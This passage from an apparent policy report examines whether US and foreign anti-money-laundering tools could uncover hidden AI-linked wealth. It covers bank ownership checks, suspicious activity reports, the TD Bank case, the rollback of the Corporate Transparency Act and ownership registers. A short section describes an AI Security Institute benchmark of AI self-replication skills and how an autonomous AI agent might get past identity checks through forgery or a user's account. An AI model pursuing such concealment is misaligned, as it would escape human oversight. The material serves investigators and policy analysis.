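| Insurers and money transmitters | AML programme, but the CDD rule's owner tests don't apply |
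| Investment advisers | No general AML programme duty yet; FinCEN postponed its 2024 rule from January 2026 to January 2028 |
| Professionals handling all-cash home sales | A 2024 rule requires reports on homes that companies and trusts buy without a mortgage; FinCEN postponed it to March 2026, and title companies have challenged it in court |
| Lawyers | No general AML duty |
| Company-formation agents | No general AML duty |

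A bank need not identify the investors in a registered adviser's fund. Because the rule for investment advisers has been delayed until 2028, the adviser has no general AML duty to identify them before then either. Some advisers check their investors anyway, because a bank or broker insists on it or because they fear dealing with someone under sanctions. The fund's broker must still monitor the fund's trades and report suspicious activity.

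The property-reporting rule has been challenged in court, so an investigator should confirm that it is in force before relying on the reports. Even then, the rule covers only housing, so it would not apply to a group that bought land for a data centre.

Lawyers and formation agents may know more about a company's real owners than its bank does, since they often draw up the agreements between those owners. In the UK and the EU, formation agents, and lawyers who handle company or property deals, must identify their clients and report suspicions. American formation agents and lawyers have no such general duty, and the laundering offences don't cover ordinary work involving lawfully obtained wealth. This is unlikely to change soon. US regulators proposed a broad reform of AML programmes in April 2026, but Venable's *Federal Regulators Propose Major Reforms to AML Requirements* (2026) notes that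 the proposal would not extend those programmes to any new kinds of business.

### AI on the customer's side

*RepliBench*, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. Every model tested failed a simple mock identity check that required forged evidence, but the institute expected newer image generators to improve the results substantially. The tests date from early 2025, so the failures are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

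Forgery matters most for an AI acting without human help, because it has no passport. A human group can present real documents. In the case of the five partners, an honest manager with a genuine passport gives the bank everything the owner tests require, so better forgery detection would reveal nothing more.

A personal AI agent can also avoid the identity check by shopping or paying bills through an account its user has already opened. The bank has verified the user, who remains responsible for the account, and doesn't run a new check when the agent starts using it. The bank may not be able to tell whether the user or the agent chose a particular payment.

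This does little harm to an investigation as long as the agent works for the account holder. If the agent takes instructions from somebody else, the account holder is in effect a nominee, and the bank's file points to the wrong person. The investigator would then need evidence from outside the bank, such as the agent provider's records of who gave the instructions.

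## Follow the payments and the reports on them

Suppose the new company gets its account, and in its fourth month $40 million arrives by wire from a foreign company the bank has never heard of. The bank may have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the government. The report would be secret and would not stop the payment. Its effect would depend on whether an investigator found it among all the others. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that financial firms filed 4.8 million SARs in that fiscal year.

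### From an alert to a report

FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, another chapter of the examiners' manual, divides the bank's work into five steps: noticing unusual activity, managing the alerts, deciding whether to report, filing the report, and watching whether the activity continues. At a large bank, most alerts come from software that compares payments with fixed rules and with the customer's expected activity. An employee's suspicion or a police inquiry can also start the process.

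An analyst then looks at the company's file, its earlier payments and public information about the sender, and may ask the company to explain. Most alerts don't lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness*. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* gives the institute's average of 21.41 hours per SAR, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. Banks have an interest in a high number, and the two estimates may not count the same tasks.

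The legal test is in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must file if a payment, or a group of payments, involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that:

- the money comes from crime, or the payment is meant to disguise money that does;
- the payment is designed to evade the BSA's own requirements; or
- the payment "has no business or apparent lawful purpose", or is unusual for this customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

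Attempted payments count, so a bank may have to report a transfer that it turned away.

The bank has 30 days to file from the day it first detects facts that may justify a report. If it has no suspect by then, it can take up to 30 more days to identify one, but no longer. If a laundering scheme is still going on, the bank must also telephone the police or another law enforcement agency immediately. The arrival of the $40 million does not itself start any of these deadlines, so none applies if the software misses the money and no employee notices it.

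### Six years of unmonitored payments at TD Bank

On 10 October 2024 TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to breaking the BSA and conspiring to launder money. Between January 2018 and April 2024 it failed to monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. The unmonitored transactions included most cheques and all domestic ACH payments, the electronic transfers used for most American wages and bills. The bank had made almost no substantial updates to its monitoring system since 2014, while its executives held down compliance spending.

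Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts between 2019 and 2023, and one of them gave TD employees gift cards worth over $57,000. The bank agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and its regulators. FinCEN's share was $1.3 billion, nearly all the penalties it imposed in fiscal year 2025.

An AI business with American customers could have received any amount by ACH at TD without those payments setting off an alert. The bank might have caught the foreign wire in the example, which is a different kind of payment. TD is also an extreme case, and its failures don't show that other banks monitor as little. But the gap lasted six years even though supervisors and auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about TD's programme. An investigator who finds no SAR on a company therefore can't conclude that its bank looked at the payments and found them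 normal.

### Secretive but lawful trading profits

The "no business or apparent lawful purpose" part of the test is the most likely to catch lawful wealth, because it doesn't require a link to crime. Suppose the company tells its bank that the $40 million is trading profit from a foreign affiliate and produces the broker's statements. Trading for profit is a business purpose, and trading firms commonly keep their methods secret. The company also told the bank to expect $300 million in its first year, so the amount is not unusual for this customer. The bank therefore has a reasonable explanation and no duty to file a report.

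The bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if it can't explain the payments, even though every dollar may be lawful. That could happen if the company refuses to say where the money came from, or if the $40 million leaves the next day for three companies that seem to do nothing. SARs are therefore more likely to be about how a hidden fortune moves between companies than about the earnings themselves.

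A bank might file anyway, because it can face penalties for failing to report, while the rule lets it report voluntarily and protects it from lawsuits over its reports. Such cautious filing would put records of some lawful AI fortunes into FinCEN's database, along with many other harmless payments.

Other firms besides the bank might also file suspicious activity reports (SARs). FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists them, including securities and futures brokers, mutual funds, insurers, casinos, money transmitters and some lenders, but not investment advisers. JD Supra's *FinCEN Issues Final Rule to Postpone Effective Date of Investment Adviser Rule* confirms that the delay in the advisers' AML rule also covers SARs, so even an adviser who understands exactly how the group makes its money has no general duty yet to report suspicious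 activity.

### The secret report and the moving money

A bank may reveal a SAR only to a short list of authorities, and not to the customer. If the bank receives a court subpoena for one, it must refuse and tell FinCEN. Officials may not release one for use in a private lawsuit either. A SAR can therefore lawfully expose a fortune to the authorities, but not to the press or to a business partner who feels cheated.

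FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), published in September with the federal bank supervisors, confirms that banks may ask a customer what a payment is for and where the money came from. Banks can even say that a delay or a closed account may be related to suspicious activity, as long as they don't reveal that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists. FinCEN accepts that a customer who knows the system might still deduce that one does. But banks ask the same questions when they have no intention of filing a SAR, and that ambiguity gives investigators some protection.

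The SAR rule also has no provision for freezing the money, so the $40 million can be gone before the bank finishes its report. The bank can decline a payment or close the account, which slows the group down, but the law leaves that decision to the bank.

British law can delay a suspicious payment. A UK bank that suspects it is about to handle criminal property normally asks the National Crime Agency for consent before going ahead. The agency has seven working days to answer, and a refusal stops the payment for another 31 days, which a court can extend. Even without an extension, a delay of about six weeks would be a serious obstacle for a group on the fast schedules in the AI scenarios. But the procedure applies only if the bank suspects a crime.

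Authorities stop money sooner when there is a victim. FinCEN runs a rapid-response programme for people and businesses that lose money to online fraud. In fiscal year 2025, victims reported $362.6 million through the programme, and FinCEN's partners froze half of it. A group that built its fortune by fraud would risk this kind of freeze from the first day, unlike one that built it by trading.

### Cash reports and the details that travel with a transfer

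Most of what financial firms send to FinCEN concerns cash. They must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong. The Treasury set this threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880.

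The rule covers only banknotes and coins. A restaurant's $11,000 cash deposit triggers a report, but the $40 million wire does not. The table lists the main reports in FinCEN's database and how likely a lawful AI fortune would be to trigger each one.

| Report | Trigger | Filings in fiscal 2025 | Would a lawful AI fortune produce one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity | Suspicion, from $5,000 at a bank | 4.8 million | Possibly, if a payment is hard to explain |
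| Currency transaction | More than $10,000 in cash in a day | 21.5 million | Rarely |
| Foreign accounts | A US person's accounts abroad, if they exceed $10,000 in total | 1.8 million | Yes, if its US owners or companies hold accounts abroad |
| Cash paid to a business | More than $10,000 | 420,400 | Rarely |
| Cash or similar instruments carried across the border | More than $10,000 | 132,400 | Rarely |

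The foreign-account report could be surprisingly useful because the account holder must file it and give each account's highest balance of the year. A group that obeyed the law would therefore tell FinCEN how much it kept in each account abroad, though the report would not cover its assets at home.

When a customer wires $3,000 or more, US financial firms must keep a record of the transfer and pass details such as the sender's name, address and account number to the next firm in the chain. The requirement to pass on these details is known as the travel rule. An investigator who finds the $40 million at the receiving bank can use them to identify the account it came from. But if the sender is a company, the details include the company's name and not the names of its owners.

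In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the threshold for record-keeping and the travel rule from $3,000 to $250 for cross-border transfers. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that they withdrew the plan effective 9 November 2026, leaving the threshold at $3,000. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* adds that the proposal would also have applied the requirements to cryptocurrency.

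The original argument for the change was that criminals increasingly moved money in small amounts. Critics replied that a $250 threshold would cover ordinary people's everyday payments. According to 蕃新聞's *美國FinCEN與聯準會撤回加密貨幣旅行規則提案 250美元門檻喊卡* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, FinCEN said it withdrew the proposal because the cryptocurrency industry had changed over more than five years and the agency wanted new public comment. The decision matters little for hidden AI wealth, because a group that buys chips or moves trading profits makes payments far above either threshold. The lower threshold would have helped mainly with a business that collects many small payments from customers abroad.

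### How investigators use the reports

The number of SARs rose from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, gives a lower figure of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, up 8% from 2024. The official count is probably higher because it includes follow-up and amended reports, which add about 20% according to Thomson Reuters.

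Investigators at 464 agencies can search the database with FinCEN's tool. Some federal agencies also copy the data into their own systems, and all these agencies together ran 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025. According to GAO, investigators typically search for a name, a date of birth or another identifying detail. The SAR on the $40 million will therefore come up if somebody already suspects the company or a person named in the report, but it may go unread if nobody does.

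A few officials do look for new suspects. The SEC and the commodities regulator each have a team that analyses BSA reports for possible breaches of the laws their agency enforces. These teams would be the most likely to notice something odd about a tiny company with huge trading profits. But they would be looking for insider trading or market manipulation, and would have no reason to continue investigating once they had ruled these out.

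GAO measured how many cash reports investigators open. Firms filed 167 million between fiscal years 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement had opened 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal by the end of the period. Even for reports from 2014, which investigators had the most time to open, the share was only 7.6%. These figures could overstate or understate use, because downloading a batch of up to 5,000 reports counts as opening them all, while reading the summary on the results screen doesn't count. Investigators probably open a larger share of suspicious activity reports (SARs), because cash reports mostly describe lawful activity.

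In the Bank Policy Institute's survey of 19 banks, those that kept track reported that law enforcement asked follow-up questions about a median of 4% of SARs. If that rate held for all 19, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. The data are from 2017, the sample contains only large banks, and the institute wants lighter rules. The figure also excludes cases where an investigator used a SAR without contacting the bank. A SAR on a single $40 million wire would presumably attract more interest than the average one, which might concern a few thousand dollars of suspected cheque fraud.

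FinCEN's numbers look much better because they start from investigations instead of reports. In fiscal year 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one BSA filing in 88.6% of the cases opened by Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators. The FBI could link 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime, and 27.4% of those into public corruption, to SARs or cash reports. But a link may be only a routine cash report that the investigation didn't need.

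A harder test is how many cases begin with a report. In 2025, 11.7% of the IRS investigators' cases did, and nearly nine in ten of those began with a SAR. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticises the BSA, points out that the share had fallen for the fourth year in a row, but wrongly gives 11.7% as the share for SARs alone, which was about 10.4%. The decline could mean that reports have become less useful, or that the IRS is getting more cases from elsewhere.

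FinCEN also surveys its users. Of the roughly 1,400 who answered in 2025, 86% said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful, and GAO has found earlier surveys of this kind unreliable. Better evidence is hard to get because users seldom record what came of the reports. GAO found in 2022 that law enforcement gave FinCEN only limited data on the reports' use and impact, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022).

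The gap between 88.6% and 11.7% suggests that the database is far better at adding to a case than at starting one. That is a serious weakness against hidden AI wealth, where the main difficulty is finding a name to search for. Once a journalist, former employee or tax inspector supplies one, an investigator could quickly find accounts and business partners in years of stored reports. Banks must also keep the documents behind each SAR for five years and hand them to law enforcement on request.

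An investigator who has a name to check can also ask banks about it through FinCEN. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN sent out 1,065 such requests, covering 6,883 people and companies, and received 64,259 positive answers. But the law requires a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or money laundering, based on credible evidence, so wealth and secrecy alone would not be enough.

### Less paperwork since October 2025

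FinCEN and the bank supervisors issued their guidance on suspicious activity reports in October 2025 to reduce work that the law had never required. Since 2000 FinCEN had suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and many banks came to treat this as a duty to review every customer they had reported. The guidance says that banks can rely on their normal monitoring instead of a separate review. A bank that keeps to the old cycle would file its second report about 150 days after it first noticed the activity.

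The guidance also confirms that a bank doesn't have to write down why it decided against filing, which could matter more to an investigation of AI wealth. If the analyst accepts the company's explanation for the $40 million, the bank may not record the explanation or why it seemed convincing. An investigator three years later would then have one less statement to compare with the facts.

FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to reform AML programmes goes further. It separates the design of a bank's programme from its day-to-day operation, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). If a programme was properly designed, supervisors would generally not take serious action against the bank unless it had significant or systemic failures in running the programme. They would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking such action. The accounting firm BDO (2026) still listed the plan as a proposal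 in late August.

FinCEN wants banks to spend more of their effort on higher risks and less on lower ones. The case for this is strong, since 24 out of 25 alerts lead to no report. The danger for an investigation of hidden AI wealth is that the government's priorities would influence what counts as a high risk. FinCEN would take into account how far a bank advances those priorities, and its publications in fiscal year 2025 dealt mainly with drug cartels, Iran, terrorism and fraud. A quiet American trading company with good paperwork resembles none of these. But TD's failures would surely count as systemic under the new standard too.

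Banks also want higher reporting thresholds. The American Bankers Association has asked for at least $30,000 for cash reports. An analysis that GAO cites found that doubling the thresholds for both cash reports and SARs would have cut cash reports by 65% and SARs by 21% in 2018. Someone investigating a billion-dollar fortune would lose very little, and the remaining reports might get more attention.

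### Banks' use of AI to detect laundering

In its April proposal, FinCEN encourages banks to use AI in their monitoring and promises that responsible experiments will not in themselves increase the risk of enforcement. The obvious appeal is fewer false alarms, but there are few independent measurements of this, and many of the available figures come from companies that sell the software.

Project Aurora, a 2023 experiment by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, planted laundering schemes in artificial payment data and compared ways of finding them. Methods that analysed payments across several banks found up to three times as many complex schemes as the rules each bank applied on its own, with up to 80% fewer false alarms. Much of the gain came from combining the banks' data, and an investigator would need that combined data to trace a group that spreads its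 accounts across banks. US law already lets banks share information about suspected laundering or terrorism, but only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing in fiscal year 2025, or 1.4% of the total.

Real payments are harder to learn from than artificial ones, because nobody knows which were laundering. ABA complains that a bank typically hears nothing after it files a SAR. A model trained on the bank's past decisions therefore learns what its analysts chose to report, including their mistakes. It would also have few, if any, examples of hidden AI wealth. Thomson Reuters predicts that AI agents will greatly increase the number of SARs without making them more useful. This is plausible as long as banks face penalties for reporting too little but not for reporting too much.

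A model that detects unusual activity, rather than known patterns of crime, might well flag a company that earns $300 million with hardly any staff. The analyst who received the alert would then ask the company to explain and get the same broker's statements as before.

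## Look for the owner in a company registry

An investigator who knows a company's name but not its bank can look the company up in an official register. In the United States, this often yields an address and an agent but no owner. Companies there are formed under state law, and GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) found that most states collect some names, such as those of directors or managers, but that these people may not own or control the business.

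The Corporate Transparency Act (CTA) was meant to fill this gap with a single federal database. FinCEN began collecting reports in January 2024. Fifteen months later, the Treasury exempted nearly every company the law covered.

### What companies originally had to report

The CTA applied to corporations, limited liability companies (LLCs) and similar entities created by filing a document with a state, and to foreign companies registered to do business in a state. Each had to send FinCEN the name, date of birth, address and identity-document number of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owned or controlled at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it.

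The CTA's control test covered everyone with substantial control of a company, whereas the banks' test stops at one manager. GAO (2026) lists the president, chief executive, chief financial officer, chief operating officer and general counsel, along with anyone who does a similar job or otherwise controls the company. If five partners held 20% each, FinCEN would have received the names of those who ran the firm, but a partner who only collected a fifth of the profits could have gone unreported.

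Companies had 30 days to report any change, so FinCEN should have learned of share sales that a bank might never notice. Companies formed from 2024 onward also had to name the person who filed the formation papers and anyone who directed the filing. These people might be lawyers or assistants, but an investigator could ask them who had hired them.

Congress exempted 23 kinds of entity, mostly because another regulator already held similar information. The exemptions covered banks, registered investment advisers and many investment funds, so a group that traded through a fund might not have had to report. They also covered large operating companies, defined as those with a US office, at least 21 full-time employees and annual gross receipts above $5 million. FinCEN considered such companies less likely to launder money.

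The employee test would have worked well against a small AI group. A company with five employees would have had to report its owners even if it earned $300 million, unless another exemption applied. That company would have been exempt if it had 21 employees and an office.

The public, including journalists and business partners, could never search the database. The law gave access to federal agencies working on national security, intelligence or law enforcement, state and local police, some regulators, and Treasury staff whose duties required it. Foreign investigators could ask a federal agency to search it on their behalf, and banks could use it to check a customer that consented.

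### From launch to deletion

The dates below come from Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* and Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The details of the lawsuit come from Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

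| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2021 | The CTA becomes law after Congress overrides President Trump's veto |
| 1 January 2024 | Reporting begins; most existing companies have a year to file |
| 3 December 2024 and 7 January 2025 | Two federal courts in Texas suspend the reporting requirements nationwide |
| 23 January 2025 | The Supreme Court lifts the first of these orders |
| 18 February 2025 | The second order lapses, and FinCEN sets a new deadline of 21 March |
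| 2 March 2025 | The Treasury stops enforcing the law against US citizens and companies |
| 26 March 2025 | An interim rule exempts US companies and US owners |
| December 2025 | A federal appeals court upholds the CTA against a broad constitutional challenge |
| 14 August 2026 | The final rule takes effect and makes the exemptions permanent |
| 27 October 2026 | Twenty states and the District of Columbia sue to overturn both rules |

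FinCEN also plans to delete the data it already holds on US companies and US persons. It will identify Americans by the passports or driver's licences they submitted, and will go through the database only once. Data about Americans in filings made after 10 February 2027 will stay. The deletion would remove almost everything in the database, since foreign companies had filed only about 15,000 of the roughly 16.4 million reports it held in March 2026, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026).

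Sidley says it is unclear whether the deletion has started, so an investigator with lawful access has good reason to search now. But most of the American reports date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody has had to update them since. They will not include a company that a group formed last summer.

Few investigators can search the registry. FinCEN gave six federal law enforcement agencies access in a pilot programme. The Postal Inspection Service and the IRS's criminal investigators withdrew in mid-2025, and the FBI's agreement expired in February 2026 without renewal. That left the Secret Service, the Drug Enforcement Administration and Homeland Security Investigations. By the end of March, FinCEN had signed one agreement outside the pilot, with a Treasury office that handles investment security. It had not yet opened access to state and local police.

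The six agencies' searches rose from June to September 2024, dropped in October and generally stayed low until March 2026. FinCEN told GAO that lawsuits, programme changes and the interim rule caused the decline. But searches fell two months before the first nationwide court order, so those events can't explain the initial drop. The agencies may have been testing a new tool in the summer, or they may have found little because most companies were not yet in the database.

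### Who still has to report

Today a company must report only if it was formed under foreign law, has registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction, and is not otherwise exempt. It must name its foreign beneficial owners but not its American ones.

FinCEN estimated that 32,556,929 companies would have to report under the original rule. The final rule's estimate is about 28,000, with about 1,800 more registering each year, according to Aschettino in *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*. That is less than a thousandth of the original estimate. The interim rule gave a different figure, about 20,000 foreign companies that had yet to file, and GAO gives a total of 124,000 in its main text but cites the 20,000 figure in a footnote.

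Even in this small group, only about 13,000 of the 28,000 companies had filed by the end of 2025, although most of the others would have been due to file by 25 April that year.

The table compares the two regimes for a few simple companies, assuming that none of them qualifies for one of the original exemptions.

| Company | Report under the 2024 rule | Report today |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware LLC owned equally by three US engineers | The company and all three engineers | None |
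| Irish company registered in Texas, owned equally by an American and an Irish resident of Dublin | The company and both owners | The company and the Irish owner |
| The same Irish company with two American owners | The company and both owners | The company, with no owners named |
| Delaware LLC owned by the Irish resident alone | The company and its owner | None |

The three engineers can still be traced. If their company has opened a bank account in recent years, the bank should have all three names, since each owns more than 25%. The company probably also applied for a federal tax number, and that form names one responsible person. An LLC with several owners normally lists them all in its tax return, although strict confidentiality rules limit who may see it. Before March 2025, an agency could have found the engineers from the company's name alone, but now it must first find the bank or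 get access to tax records.

The bigger loss is the ability to link companies that have the same owners. If the engineers owned 40 LLCs that used ten banks, each bank would know only its own customers, but the federal database should have held 40 reports naming the same three people. An investigator could have used those reports to work out which companies to add up, though not how much they were worth. No other American record makes this possible for companies in general.

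### The argument for exempting American companies

The first argument for the cutback is the cost of reporting for law-abiding businesses. FinCEN's interim rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), gives the original estimate for preparing initial reports as $21.7 billion in the first year and $3.3 billion in each later year. Updates would have cost another $1 billion in the first year and $2.3 billion a year after that. Spread over 32.6 million companies, the first-year cost of initial reports is roughly $670 each.

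That average covers a wide range. FinCEN expected a company with a simple structure to need 90 minutes and a complex one almost 11 hours, and it put the cost of a first report at between about $82 and $2,593. The three engineers would have been near the bottom. A small business might still resent paying a lawyer to explain a form that carried a threat of prison, and the law's supporters can't dismiss a total cost of billions just because each company's share is small.

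The Treasury also argues that most of these businesses are legitimate and that investigators can find owners through other means, such as bank records and subpoenas. It regards foreign companies as the greater danger. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent says the rule removes a burden on millions of owners "without compromising our national security".

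Opponents also objected to the database on privacy grounds. It would have held the home addresses and identity documents of tens of millions of people, very few of them suspects. According to Leddy, in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*, critics worried about information security, and Republican lawmakers and small-business groups pressed FinCEN to purge the reports it already had. No misuse is known so far, and FinCEN's monthly reviews of searches had found no problems by March 2026. But few people had access, so there was little opportunity for misuse.

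Privacy is a stronger argument than cost for deleting the reports companies have filed. FinCEN estimated that companies had already incurred about 40% of the first-year costs by the end of 2024, and deleting their reports won't recover that money. The interim rule had already ended the reporting duty, and GAO cites FinCEN's estimate that the final rule would save only about $233,000 more in its first year.

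The Treasury has little evidence for its claim of low yield. To exempt the companies, the Secretary had to find that their reports "would not be highly useful" against crime, and the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed in writing. Yet FinCEN conceded in the interim rule that it had not been able to do the quantitative work needed to estimate the information's value. Nobody could have measured it well then, because the database was at most about half full and only a handful of agencies could search it.

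### The argument for keeping them in

Investigators and transparency groups reply that American shell companies are a large part of the problem. According to GAO, the Treasury's own 2026 risk assessment describes cases in which such companies helped launder money from drug trafficking, cybercrime and fraud. In its 2022 assessments, the Treasury had called the lack of timely ownership information a key weakness in US anti-money-laundering rules. Scott Greytak of Transparency International U.S. told Leddy that the exemption hampers investigations of cartel finances while the administration claims to be putting maximum pressure on the cartels.

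The distinction between foreign and American companies is the weakest part of the Treasury's case. A company's nationality depends on where it was registered, and GAO confirms that foreigners can generally form and own US companies in the same way as residents. Aschettino reports that commenters on the rule raised this as an obvious way around it. The Treasury cites a FATF study in which most cases with shell companies involved a foreign one, but those cases came from many countries, so an American shell company in a German investigation would presumably have counted as foreign.

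CREW (2025), a government-ethics watchdog, also argues that the Treasury's exemption "subverts Congress' explicit intent". Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* reports that the Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse and the Republican senator Chuck Grassley asked the Treasury to explain how the exemption fitted the statute. Of the 118 comment letters FinCEN received on the change, 40 supported it, 28 opposed it and 50 were neutral.

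GAO recommended in May 2026 that FinCEN identify ways to deal with the risks that the exemptions create and give law enforcement useful information about them. It didn't call for the old rule to return. The Treasury disagreed with the recommendation.

For hidden AI wealth, the critics have the stronger argument, though the database would have been less powerful than they sometimes imply. Subpoenas and bank records work well once an investigator has a suspect and a bank, but they are a poor substitute for the database when the investigator still has to discover that 40 companies belong together. But the database didn't flag rich or powerful owners, and an agency needed an authorised purpose to search it. If nobody suspected the engineers, their three names would have been hard to notice among millions of others.

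### What could bring reporting back

The states' lawsuit is the quickest possible route. The states argue that the Treasury exceeded its authority by exempting nearly all the companies that Congress meant to cover, and that the deletion would violate federal record-keeping requirements. They want the court to strike down both rules and stop the deletion while the case continues. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) also includes the complaint that FinCEN announced the deletion without asking for public comment.

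The Treasury has a serious argument that the CTA permits the exemption. The law lets the Secretary exempt "any entity or class of entities" if the tests of public interest and usefulness are met, and it requires the Secretary to minimise burdens on business. The dispute is over whether a "class" can include nearly every entity. Weissinger and McClanahan (2026), in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, point out that since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. This helps the states, but the judge must still decide which reading is right.

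The Supreme Court could strike down the CTA in another case, which could leave the states with nothing to restore. The appeals court that upheld the law in December 2025 found that it fell within Congress's power over commerce and did not, on its face, violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The challengers asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, and their petition was still pending in August 2026.

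A later administration could also write a new rule, since the CTA is still law. Congress could settle the matter by repealing the act or by limiting the Treasury's power to grant exemptions. Foreign governments have less leverage, because neither the FATF nor the OECD can compel the United States to act. The FATF is in the middle of evaluating the United States and may criticise the cutback. Bloomberg Law's *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026) reports that the OECD made its request in June.

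If FinCEN deletes the old reports first, a restored rule would start with an almost empty database. Companies would need time to file again, and the record of who owned what in 2024 would be gone. Under the original scheme, the first report came three years after the statute. A second attempt could reuse the forms and software, but the database would probably still take more than a few months to fill after a court victory.

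### What the states collect

New York's LLC Transparency Act uses the federal definition of a reporting company. According to Debevoise's *FinCEN Finalizes Narrowed Beneficial Ownership Reporting Regime* (2026), the Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires reports only from LLCs formed under non-US law. The three engineers' Delaware company therefore doesn't have to report under the Act, even if it has an office in Manhattan. If the federal definition became broader again, New York's law could expand with it.

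Ordinary state filings vary a great deal. GAO looked at the five states with the most companies:

| State | Names collected for corporations | Names collected for LLCs |
|---|---|---|
| California, Florida, Texas | At least one director or officer | A member (owner) or manager |
| Delaware | At least one director or officer | None, though the company's agent must keep a contact person |
| New York | At least one director or officer | None, apart from reports under the new law |

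Delaware's contact person may be the best lead in the engineers' case. Since 2019 the state has also required agents to take steps to verify the identity of the customer forming the company. An investigator could therefore ask the agent who that customer was, though it might have been a law firm.

A few places require more disclosure than the CTA ever did. Alaska requires corporations to name anyone with at least 5% of the shares, and Kansas has the same threshold for members of LLCs. Washington, D.C., requires companies to name owners with more than 10%. If five partners each owned 20% of a Kansas LLC, all five would appear in its report. But people can choose where to form a company, so these rules mostly affect owners who weren't trying to hide. Lawmakers in California and Maryland rejected or dropped bills to collect beneficial owners' names, and a Massachusetts bill was still under study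 in September 2025.

### The British register

Britain, by contrast, has required most UK companies since 2016 to name their "people with significant control" in a register that anyone can search for free. The main test is holding more than 25% of the shares or votes, but people also count if they can appoint most of the directors or otherwise have significant influence or control.

British private companies must also publicly disclose their shareholders' names, so all five partners would be listed if they held the shares in their own names. A company earning hundreds of millions of pounds would normally have to publish audited accounts too, which would show the size of the business. In the United States, a private company of that size generally publishes neither its shareholders' names nor its accounts.

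For years Companies House, the agency that keeps the register, accepted almost anything people sent it. A 2023 law gave it powers to question and reject information, and it began using them in March 2024. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity. People with significant control must also do so, and those already in either role got about a year to comply.

Verification should remove invented people and stolen names. But a nominee with a genuine passport can pass the check, just as at a bank, so the investigator would still have to find the agreements and payments that reveal the real owner.

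### European registers between two laws

EU countries must keep central registers of beneficial owners, and a 2018 directive required them to open these to the public. On 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in a case from Luxembourg. The judges held that letting anyone look up an owner seriously interfered with privacy and data protection, and that the EU had not shown that this was strictly necessary. Several countries closed their public registers soon afterwards.

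Authorities can still search the registers after the judgment, and banks can still consult them for customer checks. The court also recognised that journalists and civil-society groups working against money laundering may have a legitimate interest in the information. A 2024 directive gives people who can show such an interest a right of access, which countries must put into national law by July 2026.

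A journalist who suspects a particular company may now have a good case for access to the register. Searching a whole register for unexplained AI fortunes is harder if users must explain the purpose of each search. This is a drawback of the ruling, because a curious outsider might notice a pattern that no authority is looking for.

The EU's AML Regulation will apply from 10 July 2027. It will set a common ownership threshold of 25% or more and let the European Commission lower it for types of company that carry higher risks. Until then, national rules differ. Five equal partners would each own 20%, which is below the standard threshold, so an investigator would still depend on the control test or on shareholder lists.

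### Whether registers are accurate

The early British register shows that company filings can be unreliable. For *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness analysed the register's data and found more than 4,000 beneficial owners listed as under the age of two, and five people who appeared to control over 6,000 companies between them. Some of these entries were probably typing errors. The group could find them only because the data was public, and nobody outside government could have run the same test on FinCEN's database.

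Such an analysis catches obvious errors, but it would not have flagged a plausible adult with a plausible address, which is what a careful group would enter. The number of babies on a register is therefore evidence that the registrar checked little, but it can't be used to estimate how many owners lied.

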